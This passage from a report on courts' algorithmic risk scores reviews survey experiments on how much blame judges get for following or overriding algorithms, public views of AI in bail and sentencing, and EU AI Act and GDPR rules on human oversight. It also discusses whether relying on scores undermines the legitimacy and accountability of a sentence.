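Respondents then rated how much they blamed each actor in the story, from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal"). The researchers rescaled these answers to run from 0 to 1. If that range is treated as 100 points, one step in the original answers is worth about 11 points.

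Drawing on critics such as Surden, the researchers predicted that a judge who followed the algorithm would get less blame than one who decided alone, and that a judge who rejected its advice would get more. They expected a probation officer's advice to protect the judge from blame about as well as an algorithm's, and advice from both to protect the judge most.

The researchers drew three samples to match the US population. The first experiment combined 923 people from an online survey in June 2021 with 1,842 from a panel run by the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago. The second, in March 2022, had 1,423 new respondents and only three versions of the story: the judge decides alone, follows the algorithm or rejects its advice. Excluding people who failed attention checks removed 38% of the 2021 online sample and 61% of the 2022 sample. Those who remained may read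 more carefully than the average voter.

### Following the algorithm did not reduce blame

| Comparison | Predicted blame | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge follows algorithm, compared with judge alone | Less | 9 points more (about 4 to 14) | Slightly more, could be chance |
| Judge rejects algorithm, compared with judge alone | More | 6 points more (about 1 to 11) | Slightly more, could be chance |
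| Judge rejects algorithm, compared with judge who follows it | More | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the statistical power that Ozer and colleagues report. Nine points is less than one step on the original ten-step scale. The effects in the first experiment were small, from 0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied). Reading about the advice made no difference to whether respondents would vote for the judge.

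Either experiment could have missed a reduction in blame of two or three points. The first had a 96% chance of detecting an effect as large as the largest it found and a 60% chance of detecting one as large as the smallest, which was 5.3 points. This implies that it could reliably detect a change of six or seven points. The second could detect a change of about six points if its three groups were of equal size. But the estimated effect in both experiments was an increase in blame, so a large reduction is very unlikely, at least for a story like this one.

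When the algorithm had recommended probation, respondents blamed it for the mistake but did not blame the judge any less, so the total blame grew. In Albright's model, by contrast, the amount of blame is fixed, and the judge is better off because someone else takes part of it.

A study of how much people blame an algorithm cannot show whether the algorithm protects the judge from blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) told people that judges in Broward County were taking advice on bail from an AI program and from another human judge. The part of the study about advice asked how responsible the adviser was. Someone could hold the program fully responsible without blaming the judge any less.

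Respondents in the experiments by Ozer and colleagues also gave algorithms no special standing as advisers. In the first experiment, they blamed the judge about equally whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both.

### Trust in experts and the duty to judge

The second experiment asked respondents to rate their distrust of seven types of expert. Trust in experts had almost no bearing on blame when the judge decided alone. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the man, the most trusting respondents blamed the judge about 33% more than the least trusting did. With such respondents, a judge does take a risk by overriding an algorithm, as Surden feared. But they were a minority, and most respondents apparently thought a judge could reasonably reject such advice.

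When the judge followed the algorithm, respondents who trusted algorithms most placed about 17% less blame on the judge than those who trusted them least, though this difference could be due to chance. In the first experiment, respondents with more trust in algorithms also seemed to blame the judge less for following one. The estimate was 0.11 lower on the 0-to-1 scale, with an interval from 0.23 lower to almost exactly zero. If following an algorithm reduces the blame on a judge at all, it probably does so among people who already trust such advice.

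The other pattern is that respondents assigned more blame when they thought the judge had given up a duty by relying too little on personal judgment. After reading the story, they said whose evaluation the decision reflected, the judge's or the adviser's, and whose it should have reflected. Those who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. One respondent said of judges that "they hold the office".

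Ozer and colleagues estimate that this route added 1.7 points of blame, with an interval from 0.7 to 3. That is about two-thirds of the total effect of following the algorithm in the second experiment, so the total was only about 2.6 points. This explanation is less secure than the main results because the researchers randomly assigned the advice but not people's opinions about the judge's duty. A respondent already angry about the death might have decided afterwards that the judge should have thought harder. The researchers also warn that the estimate is not very robust.

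If the explanation is right, a judge who defends a bad release by citing the score may attract more blame, because some people will take the defence as an admission that the judge let a formula decide. Judge Hall told Esthappan that he sometimes cited the score when explaining his decisions to victims.

### Why judges might still expect cover

Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score protected their reputations, and judges in Kentucky released more people when the legislature recommended release. Several explanations can reconcile this with a public that does not seem to offer judges much protection from blame.

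Judges may be wrong about whom the public blames. Such a mistake could persist because few of the people a judge releases commit a crime that makes the news, so she has little chance to find out whether citing a score reduces the blame she receives. The attacks on the judge in Lina's case in Spain are mildly consistent with this explanation. Researchers could test it by showing judges the story of the drunk driver and asking them to guess how the public answered.

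The explanation also holds only if judges were thinking about blame. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) studied how judges responded to explanations of PSA recommendations. Several said that they deferred to the recommendation in certain circumstances, and one had taken the training as an instruction to follow it, which would be a reason to defer even without any concern about blame. In the training, judges were in fact told that they kept the final decision, but also that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

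A second possibility is that judges worry about a narrower audience than the general public. The judges Esthappan interviewed in the South spoke of the local newspaper, and an elected judge also has to think about opponents. An opponent can attack a judge more effectively for ignoring a warning than for releasing a defendant, even if most voters would not have drawn that distinction themselves. Reporters, lawyers and senior colleagues may also trust experts more than the average citizen does. If so, they would resemble the respondents who punished the judge for overriding the algorithm.

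This fits Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that judges complied more with recommendations to detain just before a competitive election. However, it explains why a judge would avoid overriding a high score better than it explains Kentucky, where the recommendation was to release. For it to apply there, judges would have to expect opponents to criticize a bad release less because the legislature had recommended it. No experiment on reporters or campaign opponents supports or contradicts that.

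A paragraph of text may also be a poor substitute for a real scandal. Survey respondents have no connection to the victim and have not spent a week reading angry headlines. In a real case, people usually learn about the score from someone who wants to attack or defend the judge, and that person's presentation of it may matter more than the score itself. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that their results could depend heavily on wording, because the stories with advice had to be worded differently from the one without it.

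The survey's story also differs from Kentucky's situation in ways that could hide an effect. The advice in the story came from an algorithm "designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts", whereas Kentucky's came from elected lawmakers. Respondents told that a law recommended release might well shift some blame to the people who passed it. The release in the story also turned out about as badly as a release can. Most failures before trial are missed hearings or lesser offences, and people may be more willing to excuse a judge for those.

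Of these explanations, the difference between a legislature and an algorithm seems the most important, because it weakens the comparison with Kentucky without assuming that judges are mistaken. The experiments are strong evidence against the broader claim that the public will forgive a judge because a computer agreed with her, but weaker evidence about a judge who can cite a statute. They also don't test how the public reacts to needless detention, since every version of the story ends with a release that went wrong.

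### Judges who use AI in bail and sentencing

People assign blame when a decision has gone badly. Other experiments mention no bad outcome and measure perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a court's authority and think its procedure is fair.

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, surveyed 900 Americans about bail and another 900 about sentencing. They recruited roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white participants. Each person read about a judge who relied on her own expertise, combined it with an AI tool, or relied entirely on the tool. Participants rated legitimacy and procedural fairness from 1 to 5. They also picked words from a list to describe the judge's approach. The researchers added a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and subtracted one for each negative word, such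 as "biased".

| How the judge decides | Legitimacy | Procedural fairness | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and AI | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

Every difference between neighbouring rows is statistically significant, but the legitimacy ratings vary little. Using AI as an aid lowered the rating by 0.08 points out of 5, about a fifth of a standard deviation. One reason may be that most of the questions were about judges in general, for example whether "judges are fair and impartial", and one short story is unlikely to change people's views on that. The word scores, which were about the judge in the story, fell much further when the judge relied on AI alone.

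Ratings of legitimacy and fairness followed much the same pattern for sentencing as for bail, but the word scores were more negative for AI in sentencing. A plausible reason is that a sentence also has to express blame and mercy, which several participants thought a machine could not weigh. One wrote that AI "does not allow for decisions based on mitigating or aggravating circumstances".

Fine and colleagues' figures only weakly support their suggestion that Black participants were more open to AI in court. Black participants gave judges higher legitimacy ratings on average (3.30, against 3.21 for white and 3.19 for Hispanic participants), but that average includes judges who used no AI. The effect of AI on legitimacy ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. For procedural fairness, the pattern depended on whether the case concerned bail or sentencing.

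People who thought judges trusted AI also tended to trust it more themselves, and the link was stronger among Black participants than white ones. This is a correlation between two answers in the same survey, so it does not show that a judge's endorsement would make anyone trust AI more.

### How much human review is enough

Research on AI judges more broadly has found a similar preference for humans. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments to test whether people see proceedings led by a machine as less fair. People generally did, but in some circumstances they thought a robot court was no less fair than a human one.

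Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* that people rated legal decisions by an AI judge as significantly less fair than those by a human judge, but saw decisions made by a human and an AI together in much the same way as human ones.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the human has to do, using 7,651 responses from two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Arbitration settles disputes outside the courts, so only part of the evidence concerns criminal cases. Participants judged a decision by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to a University of Hong Kong seminar summary of the same title (2026), the researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

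People thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human review, even a brief one, closed the gap. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This finding is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that Black Americans are especially open to AI in court, although the two studies asked different questions.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that a court could make a flawed algorithm look acceptable by having a person approve its output with little scrutiny. A five-minute bail hearing that opens with a statement about a validated risk assessment might easily satisfy the public, even if the judge never considers the score.

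The respondents in the drunk-driving study seem to have been more demanding, since some faulted the judge for relying on the algorithm. They had just read about a death and were assigning blame rather than rating a procedure. People may well accept a quick human check when nothing has gone wrong but, after a disaster, ask why the judge did not do more. Researchers have not yet asked the same people both questions, before and after they learn the outcome.

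## European law: rules that keep a human responsible

If the public accepts even a brief human review of an algorithm's advice, courts need another reason to review it properly, and European Union law is meant to provide one. The AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, treats AI that predicts reoffending as "high-risk" and requires its makers to design it so that people can oversee it. Older data protection rules restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Under both, much depends on whether the person in charge actually makes the decision or just signs off on the algorithm's output.

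### Which court tools are high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One entry covers AI that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. Another covers AI that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. A third covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

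A court's risk score doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The entry on reoffending names law enforcement authorities rather than courts, and a score does not interpret the law. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page still puts criminal courts' reoffending tools under that entry, and puts tools that estimate partner violence, for instance when a court issues a restraining order, under the entry on victims. This is only the view of the EU's executive, and judges may read the annex differently. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still out for consultation in May 2026.

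Some listed systems are not classed as high-risk because they do only narrow or preparatory work, such as checking that a probation officer has filled in every field of a form. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, so it includes risk scoring. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page also classes court software that drafts judgments as high-risk, but not software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload.

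These rules apply only to "AI systems", and many risk tools may not meet the Act's definition. It requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The PSA is a doubtful case because a regression produced its weights, but a clerk can now add up the points by hand. Spain's VioGén raises the same doubt because its formula does not learn from new cases, although the European Commission calls domestic-violence risk systems a "classic example" of the entry on victims. If checklists fall outside the Act, a court could avoid the Act's duties by choosing a simpler tool. Exempting simpler tools would make little sense as a protection against deference, since even a roll of the dice has swayed legal professionals.

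### A narrow ban on predicting crime

The Act bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban exists because the authorities should judge people on what they have done rather than on what a profile suggests they will do. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

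An authority cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact to the profile, because the guidelines require any further element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The guidelines also mention judges who assess the risk of reoffending before ordering pretrial detention, so the ban can in principle apply in court. It will seldom matter there, because a defendant is before a judge as a result of an arrest or a conviction, and the European Commission treats a conviction, or detention on suspicion of an offence, as a verifiable fact that links the person to a crime.

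This reading is generous to the tools. A conviction establishes a past offence, but a score may still predict reoffending largely from personal characteristics. Virginia's tool gave more points for being under 30 than for five or more earlier incarcerations. In Europe it would probably be classed as high-risk rather than prohibited, if it counted as AI at all.

The ban became enforceable in August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, knew of no enforcement action under any of the Act's prohibitions. Other pressure has had more effect, as in the case of OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used around 44,000 times a year. The group's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes an investigation which found that OxRec misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The justice ministry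 told the service to fix the algorithm or stop using it.

### What oversight requires

Article 14 contains the Act's main rule on human oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that makes the system, must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
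- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely
- "remain aware" of automation bias.

This law is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but it calls only for awareness of it. Judges who know about a bias can still be influenced by it. In the experiments, Wisconsin's written warning changed people's estimates of risk but not their bail decisions.

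The rule also places much of the burden on the company that provides the system, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For a bail judge, the context is a five-minute hearing, a thin file and perhaps an election, none of which a software company can change. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A judge always has the authority, but a court that took "support" seriously would also have to give her enough time.

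The Act is stricter about identifying people from biometric data, such as their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match from a remote identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national law can waive this for the police. The Act doesn't require this confirmation for risk scores. One reason may be that people can check a match by comparing the face with a photograph, but have no similar way to check that a defendant's risk is 35%.

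For courts, *Recital 61* adds that AI may support judges' decision-making but not replace it, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own, and "human-driven" is a loose standard. It clearly rules out the binding formula in Albright's fourth arrangement, where nobody exercises discretion, but it is much less clear whether it rules out a judge who signs every recommendation after a glance.

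### A right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a defendant ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the defendant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the court, as the system's user, must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

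This comes closer than Wisconsin's rules to what a defendant needs. Wisconsin judges must give other reasons that support the sentence, but they can do so without revealing what the score contributed. A court that had to explain the system's role would have to address that contribution.

The right may still be easy to avoid. National or EU law can restrict it, and the accompanying recital (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*) describes it as applying when a decision is based "mainly" on the output. A judge could argue that she owes no explanation because the score was only one factor among many, but the defendant would need the explanation to check whether that was true. *The Right to Explanation*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, criticises Article 86 as weak on enforceability and accountability.

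### What applies now

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed many of them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It did so through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the delay for high-risk systems the regulation's most consequential change.

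| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Oversight, logs and other high-risk duties for new court tools | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for unchanged tools already in public use | 2 August 2030 |

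The second row concerns AI literacy. Organisations that use AI originally had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Some judges in Pennsylvania could not find the risk tool's box on their own form, which shows why training matters.

The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A defendant who invoked the right today might find that it does not yet cover any system.

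The last row could matter most. A tool in use before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its designers change it significantly or, if public authorities use it, until August 2030 at the latest. The grace period applies to the model rather than to each copy, so a court could install an old, unchanged tool in 2029 and still benefit. If VioGén counts as AI, the Spanish ministry also has until August 2030. The rule gives authorities a small incentive to leave a weak tool unchanged, because a major improvement could make the duties apply sooner.

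### When the score is the decision

Under the AI Act, the judge makes the decision and the software assists. The EU Court of Justice questioned that division in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about credit. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept secret how it weighted each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

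The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

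The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could deny having made one, and the bank could not explain a formula it had never seen. A defendant with a COMPAS score is in a similar position, because the judge cannot explain the formula and the vendor does not pass sentence. The European Commission has since cited the ruling for the principle that a score can be an automated decision even if a different organisation makes the final decision.

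The ruling does not directly bind criminal courts, because the GDPR excludes the work of authorities that prosecute crimes and carry out punishments. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers that work. Its Article 11 similarly bans solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them. A national law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the directive also prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, such as race or health.

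Since the wording is so similar, a court might well apply the SCHUFA reasoning to a risk score. It would then have to determine how strongly the judge draws on the score. The evidence in SCHUFA was how often decisions matched the score. That would not be enough in a criminal court, because a judge who detains nearly everyone with a high score might have detained most of them without it.

Judges in the American field studies followed algorithms far less often than the German banks did. In Dane County and in the city that Angelova and her colleagues studied, judges rejected about half of the harsher recommendations. Spanish police officers are closer to the banks, since they seldom change VioGén's ratings.

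A judge who nearly always followed high scores would need to show that she had examined facts the score leaves out and was willing to depart from it because of them. If she could not, the office that produced the score might have to answer for it as a decision that needs its own legal basis and safeguards, even though the judge signed the final order. This is the most useful part of the ruling for accountability, because it allows the people who built the score to be held responsible without proof that the judge did anything wrong.

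### Can people do the job the law gives them?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and found two basic problems. People are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and knowing when to override it. And because the policies are written as if people can do this, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An official can answer objections to a tool by pointing to the person who has the final say.

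The evidence on American courts supports much of the first point. Laypeople moved their predictions towards altered COMPAS scores without becoming more accurate, and most of the bail judges in Angelova and her colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But Green's criticism applies more to judges who follow scores too readily than to judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania, who often ignored them. In Dane County, the commissioner's discretion partly corrected a formula that recommended cash bail too often.

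Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for a technological system's failure can fall on the nearest human, who had little control over the system. Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system rather than the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators, and the crash of Air France flight 447, where much of it fell on the pilots.

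Elish's account fits some of the people around a risk score better than others. A judge controls her own decision far more than a pilot controls a failing autopilot, since she can set the score aside without consequence. A Spanish police officer has less freedom, because he answers for the final VioGén rating but may only raise it. The survey experiments by Ozer and colleagues also partly fit the account, since bad advice from an algorithm did not reduce the blame placed on the judge.

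The case for keeping a human responsible is that a defendant needs someone who must give reasons, whom a higher court can correct, and whom voters in some places can remove. This applies even if that person predicts no better than the software.

People outside the trial court can also check some of the oversight. An appeal court can read a judge's reasons, and researchers can compare override rates between judges. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. Each kind of record has gaps. Article 26 requires users to keep the logs for only six months, unless other law sets a different period, while Virginia's researchers followed people for three years to see who reoffended. An override rate shows how often a judge departs from the score, but not whether she does so in the right cases. To find out whether its judges defer to the score, a court has to withhold it in some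 cases, as Dane County did.

Green proposes moving the burden to institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review the case. The judge could still be answerable under this proposal, which seems better than relying on her alone. Article 14 goes part of the way. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but sets no test of whether they do.

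### Idaho, China and England

A 2019 Idaho law regulates access to the tool rather than the judge's state of mind. The public has a right to inspect the data and records used to build and validate a pretrial risk tool, and a defendant can see every calculation behind his own score. Nobody can use trade secrecy to withhold this from a party to a criminal case. Eric Loomis could have used such a right to find out how much his 12 arrests counted, but the Idaho law covers only pretrial tools, and his score came at sentencing.

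China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is only for reference, and judges remain responsible for their rulings. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. But the opinion also encourages systems that warn when a ruling deviates from the usual outcome in similar cases. Judges may hesitate to disregard AI output if other software reports the deviation to their superiors.

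In England and Wales, the judiciary updated its guidance on AI in October 2025, mainly to address chatbots and other text-generating tools. Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. The guidance accepts AI for tasks such as summarising long texts, provided judges take care over accuracy, but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Judges are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a party may never learn that a chatbot summarised the papers.

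## Does leaning on a score make a sentence less legitimate?

A judge can follow every rule on human oversight and still impose a sentence that nobody should accept. A sentence has normative legitimacy if people should accept it. Opinion surveys cannot settle whether they should, because the public may accept an unfair procedure or reject a fair one. Critics object that a judge who relies on a risk score no longer has reasons of her own and punishes the defendant for what other people did, that the defendant cannot challenge a secret formula, and that nobody answers for the result. Some of these objections apply to every score, and others only to particular tools or courts.

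### Reasons the judge can defend

Prison is a harm that the state inflicts on purpose, so the state owes the prisoner reasons for it. The judge has to have those reasons herself, or she cannot defend them when he disputes them. If she adds six months only because his risk score is high, she can repeat the score but cannot explain why it justifies six more months. The part of Paul Zilly's sentence that Judge Babler attributed to COMPAS is close to an example of this.

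Defenders of scores can reply that judges have long relied on other people's advice. In England and Wales, probation officers recommend sentences in their reports, and Russell Webster's *Fewer PSRs = less community sentences?* reports that courts' agreement with these recommendations rose from 68% to 72% between 2012–13 and 2016–17. *The Role of the Probation Officer in the Sentencing Process* (1985) considered whether such agreement arises because officers guess what the judge wants, and found instead that their recommendations had a substantial direct effect on sentences. Liberal and conservative officers also made significantly different recommendations, so a defendant's sentence could depend partly on the politics of the officer who wrote the report.

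Sentencing guidelines also influence judges, even when someone has miscalculated the recommended sentence. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) examines Maryland, where one in ten recommendations contained such an error. The influence was strongest for rarer crimes with more complicated sentencing. For property crimes, which judges see often, there was no evidence of a direct effect.

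If outside influence alone made a sentence illegitimate, few sentences would be legitimate. But when a miscalculated guideline leads a judge to give a longer sentence, the judge has no good reason for the extra months. The Maryland errors are therefore evidence of a defect in relying on guidelines, and they don't justify the same defect in relying on risk scores.

Scores also differ from older kinds of advice. A guideline reflects a view of how much punishment an offence deserves, and a judge can adopt that view as her own reason. A probation officer can answer questions in court. A score gives only a likelihood, so the judge still has to explain why that likelihood should change the sentence.

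### One sentence, two explanations

Suppose a court convicts a 20-year-old man of burglary in a state that lets judges count risk when they set a prison term. The maximum sentence is five years. A published checklist gives him 9 points, and a score of 8 or more counts as "high" risk. Two judges would each send him to prison for 30 months.

The first judge says only that he scored 9, which is high risk, and that the sentence is 30 months.

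The second judge says the burglary deserves 24 months, given the defendant's age. She adds six months because he committed three other burglaries in the past two years, and because 40 in 100 people with his score were convicted again within three years. She would have added more, but he has started drug treatment, which the checklist does not count.

The man appeals, and his lawyer proves that another man committed one of the three earlier burglaries. Correcting the record lowers his score from 9 to 8.

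| Question for the appeal court | Judge cites only the score | Judge explains its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mistake matter? | Apparently not, since 8 is still "high" | Yes, it undermines part of the reason for the extra six months |
| How much time did risk add? | Unknown | Six months |
| Did the judge count his record twice? | Nothing to check | The court can ask whether the 24 months already reflected it |
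| Did she look beyond the checklist? | No sign of it | Yes, she considered his treatment |
| What would she have done without the score? | Unknown | Still unknown, because she gives the record and the score together |

The first sentence may be easier to overturn in a place like Wisconsin, where a judge must support it with reasons other than the score. If it were overturned, the case would probably go back for a fuller explanation, and the judge could impose the same 30 months. The second explanation gives the man a specific argument for a shorter term. He might still lose, since appeal courts usually defer to trial judges on severity, but the court would have answered his actual objection.

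A judge can also write good reasons for a decision she made on other grounds. Those reasons still constrain her somewhat, because the next defendant with two earlier burglaries and a place in a treatment program can quote them and ask for the same approach.

### Punishment for what other people did

The burglar belongs to a group in which 40 of 100 people were convicted again. If he is like the other 60, he serves the extra months because of crimes that other people in the group committed.

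Any prediction about a defendant relies on what happened to other people, including one that a judge makes without a score. A judge who expects drug treatment to keep a man out of trouble is relying on how others did after treatment, although she hasn't counted them. Her experience may also share a flaw with the score's data, since both depend partly on whom the police arrest.

A narrower version of the complaint concerns the choice of formula. Designers can usually build many formulas that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem using researchers' access to RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use routinely. If one formula rates the burglar "high" and an equally accurate one rates him "moderate", accuracy gives no reason to prefer the first.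 But his result would depend on similar luck if a judge decided without a formula. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* found that a bail magistrate in Harris County, Texas, decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time.

The complaint about groups reflects a disagreement over whether punishment should depend on prediction at all. A judge at a bail hearing must assess what the defendant may do, so a forecast is at least relevant. Whether it is relevant to a sentence depends on what punishment is for. On a strictly retributive view, a burglar should serve time for the burglary he committed, and a forecast would not justify six more months whether it was right 60% or 95% of the time. If a prison sentence may also be used to protect the public, a judge who ignores the best available forecast will probably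 lock up some of the wrong people.

On a middle view, the offence sets the longest permissible sentence and a prediction may only shorten it. The burglar's 24 months would then be the limit, and the extra six would be wrong whether they came from a score or the judge's own hunch. This seems the easiest use of a score to defend at sentencing, because nobody is punished more than the crime deserves. But it is hard to maintain in practice. Virginia introduced its tool only to spare people prison, yet sentences rose for the defendants with the highest scores.

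### Inspecting a formula and questioning a judge

Mystal (2026) argues in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?* that AI for the courts is a proprietary product whose reasoning cannot be "exposed, analyzed, or argued against on appeal", and that its owners can alter it in secret. He is writing about commercial AI in general, including language models. His criticism applies partly to COMPAS, because Eric Loomis could check the answers about him but not how they were weighted. It does not apply to the PSA, whose point tables are public.

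The Harris County study goes further and argues that public formulas are easier to inspect than judges, whom its researchers call black boxes. A researcher can test a formula for bias by running it on thousands of cases, and its designers can then correct it, but nobody can find out what one judge would have decided in thousands of cases she never heard. A formula also always gives the same score to two people with the same recorded facts. The study's researchers do not want formulas to replace judges, partly because court records contain so many errors that defendants need a person who can correct them.

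The researchers did gain some insight into how the magistrates decided. They took 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates and looked for decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions, that would reproduce each magistrate's choices. For 17 of the 21, a small tree matched at least 85% of decisions. That figure overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their best trees could predict.

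The cases the researchers removed show what a formula leaves out. They read the records of 100 of them and traced every one to a form error or to facts missing from the database. This was possible because magistrates write their reasons on a form and certify that they have explained them to the defendant or his lawyer. In two cases, the database recorded the same charge of assaulting a family member. One man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him without payment. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate required money bail.

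Written reasons can miss patterns in a magistrate's decisions. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 facts most useful for predicting the decision. This does not prove discrimination, because race may be correlated with something the database does not record, but magistrates would be unlikely to write race on a form as a reason. Finding such patterns requires analysing many decisions together.

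The study is right that a public formula is easier to inspect. It is less convincing when it calls such formulas "more accountable" because people can debate whether they are accurate and fair. Accountability needs someone to answer to, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls this a forum, and says it must receive an explanation, be able to question it, and be able to pass a judgment that may have consequences. He adds that transparency alone is not enough, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the disclosed information.

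The burglar's lawyer can see in the published point table that an earlier burglary adds one point. She can't learn from the table why it adds one point rather than two, and a table can't be held accountable if the reason is a bad one. The people who chose the points could explain their choice, but publishing the table doesn't oblige them to.

### A gap in responsibility, or too many hands

Some philosophers think that software can leave nobody responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. He gives the example of a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale, and the building's managers did not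 choose the new settings. If nobody had enough control, it would be unjust to blame anybody.

Courts' risk tools mostly do not fit this description. The points on a checklist stay the same until someone changes them, so its designers can work out in advance what score any set of answers will produce. Matthias contrasts learning machines with older expert systems, whose explicit rules people can inspect and correct at any time. COMPAS is secret, but its vendor still controls it. A tool that adjusted its own weights after every new arrest would come closer to Matthias's responsibility gap.

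Matthias also considers having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for one of his examples, a cancer-detection system meant for places without a pathologist, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Every court has a judge, so this objection does not apply to courts in the same way. It still has some force in a five-minute hearing, if the court uses the score because the judge has no time to examine the case.

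The difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands is more familiar and fits risk scores better. When many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to work out who did what and whom to hold to account. With a risk score, a vendor or foundation writes the formula, an agency or legislature sets the cut-off, an official enters the facts, and a judge decides.

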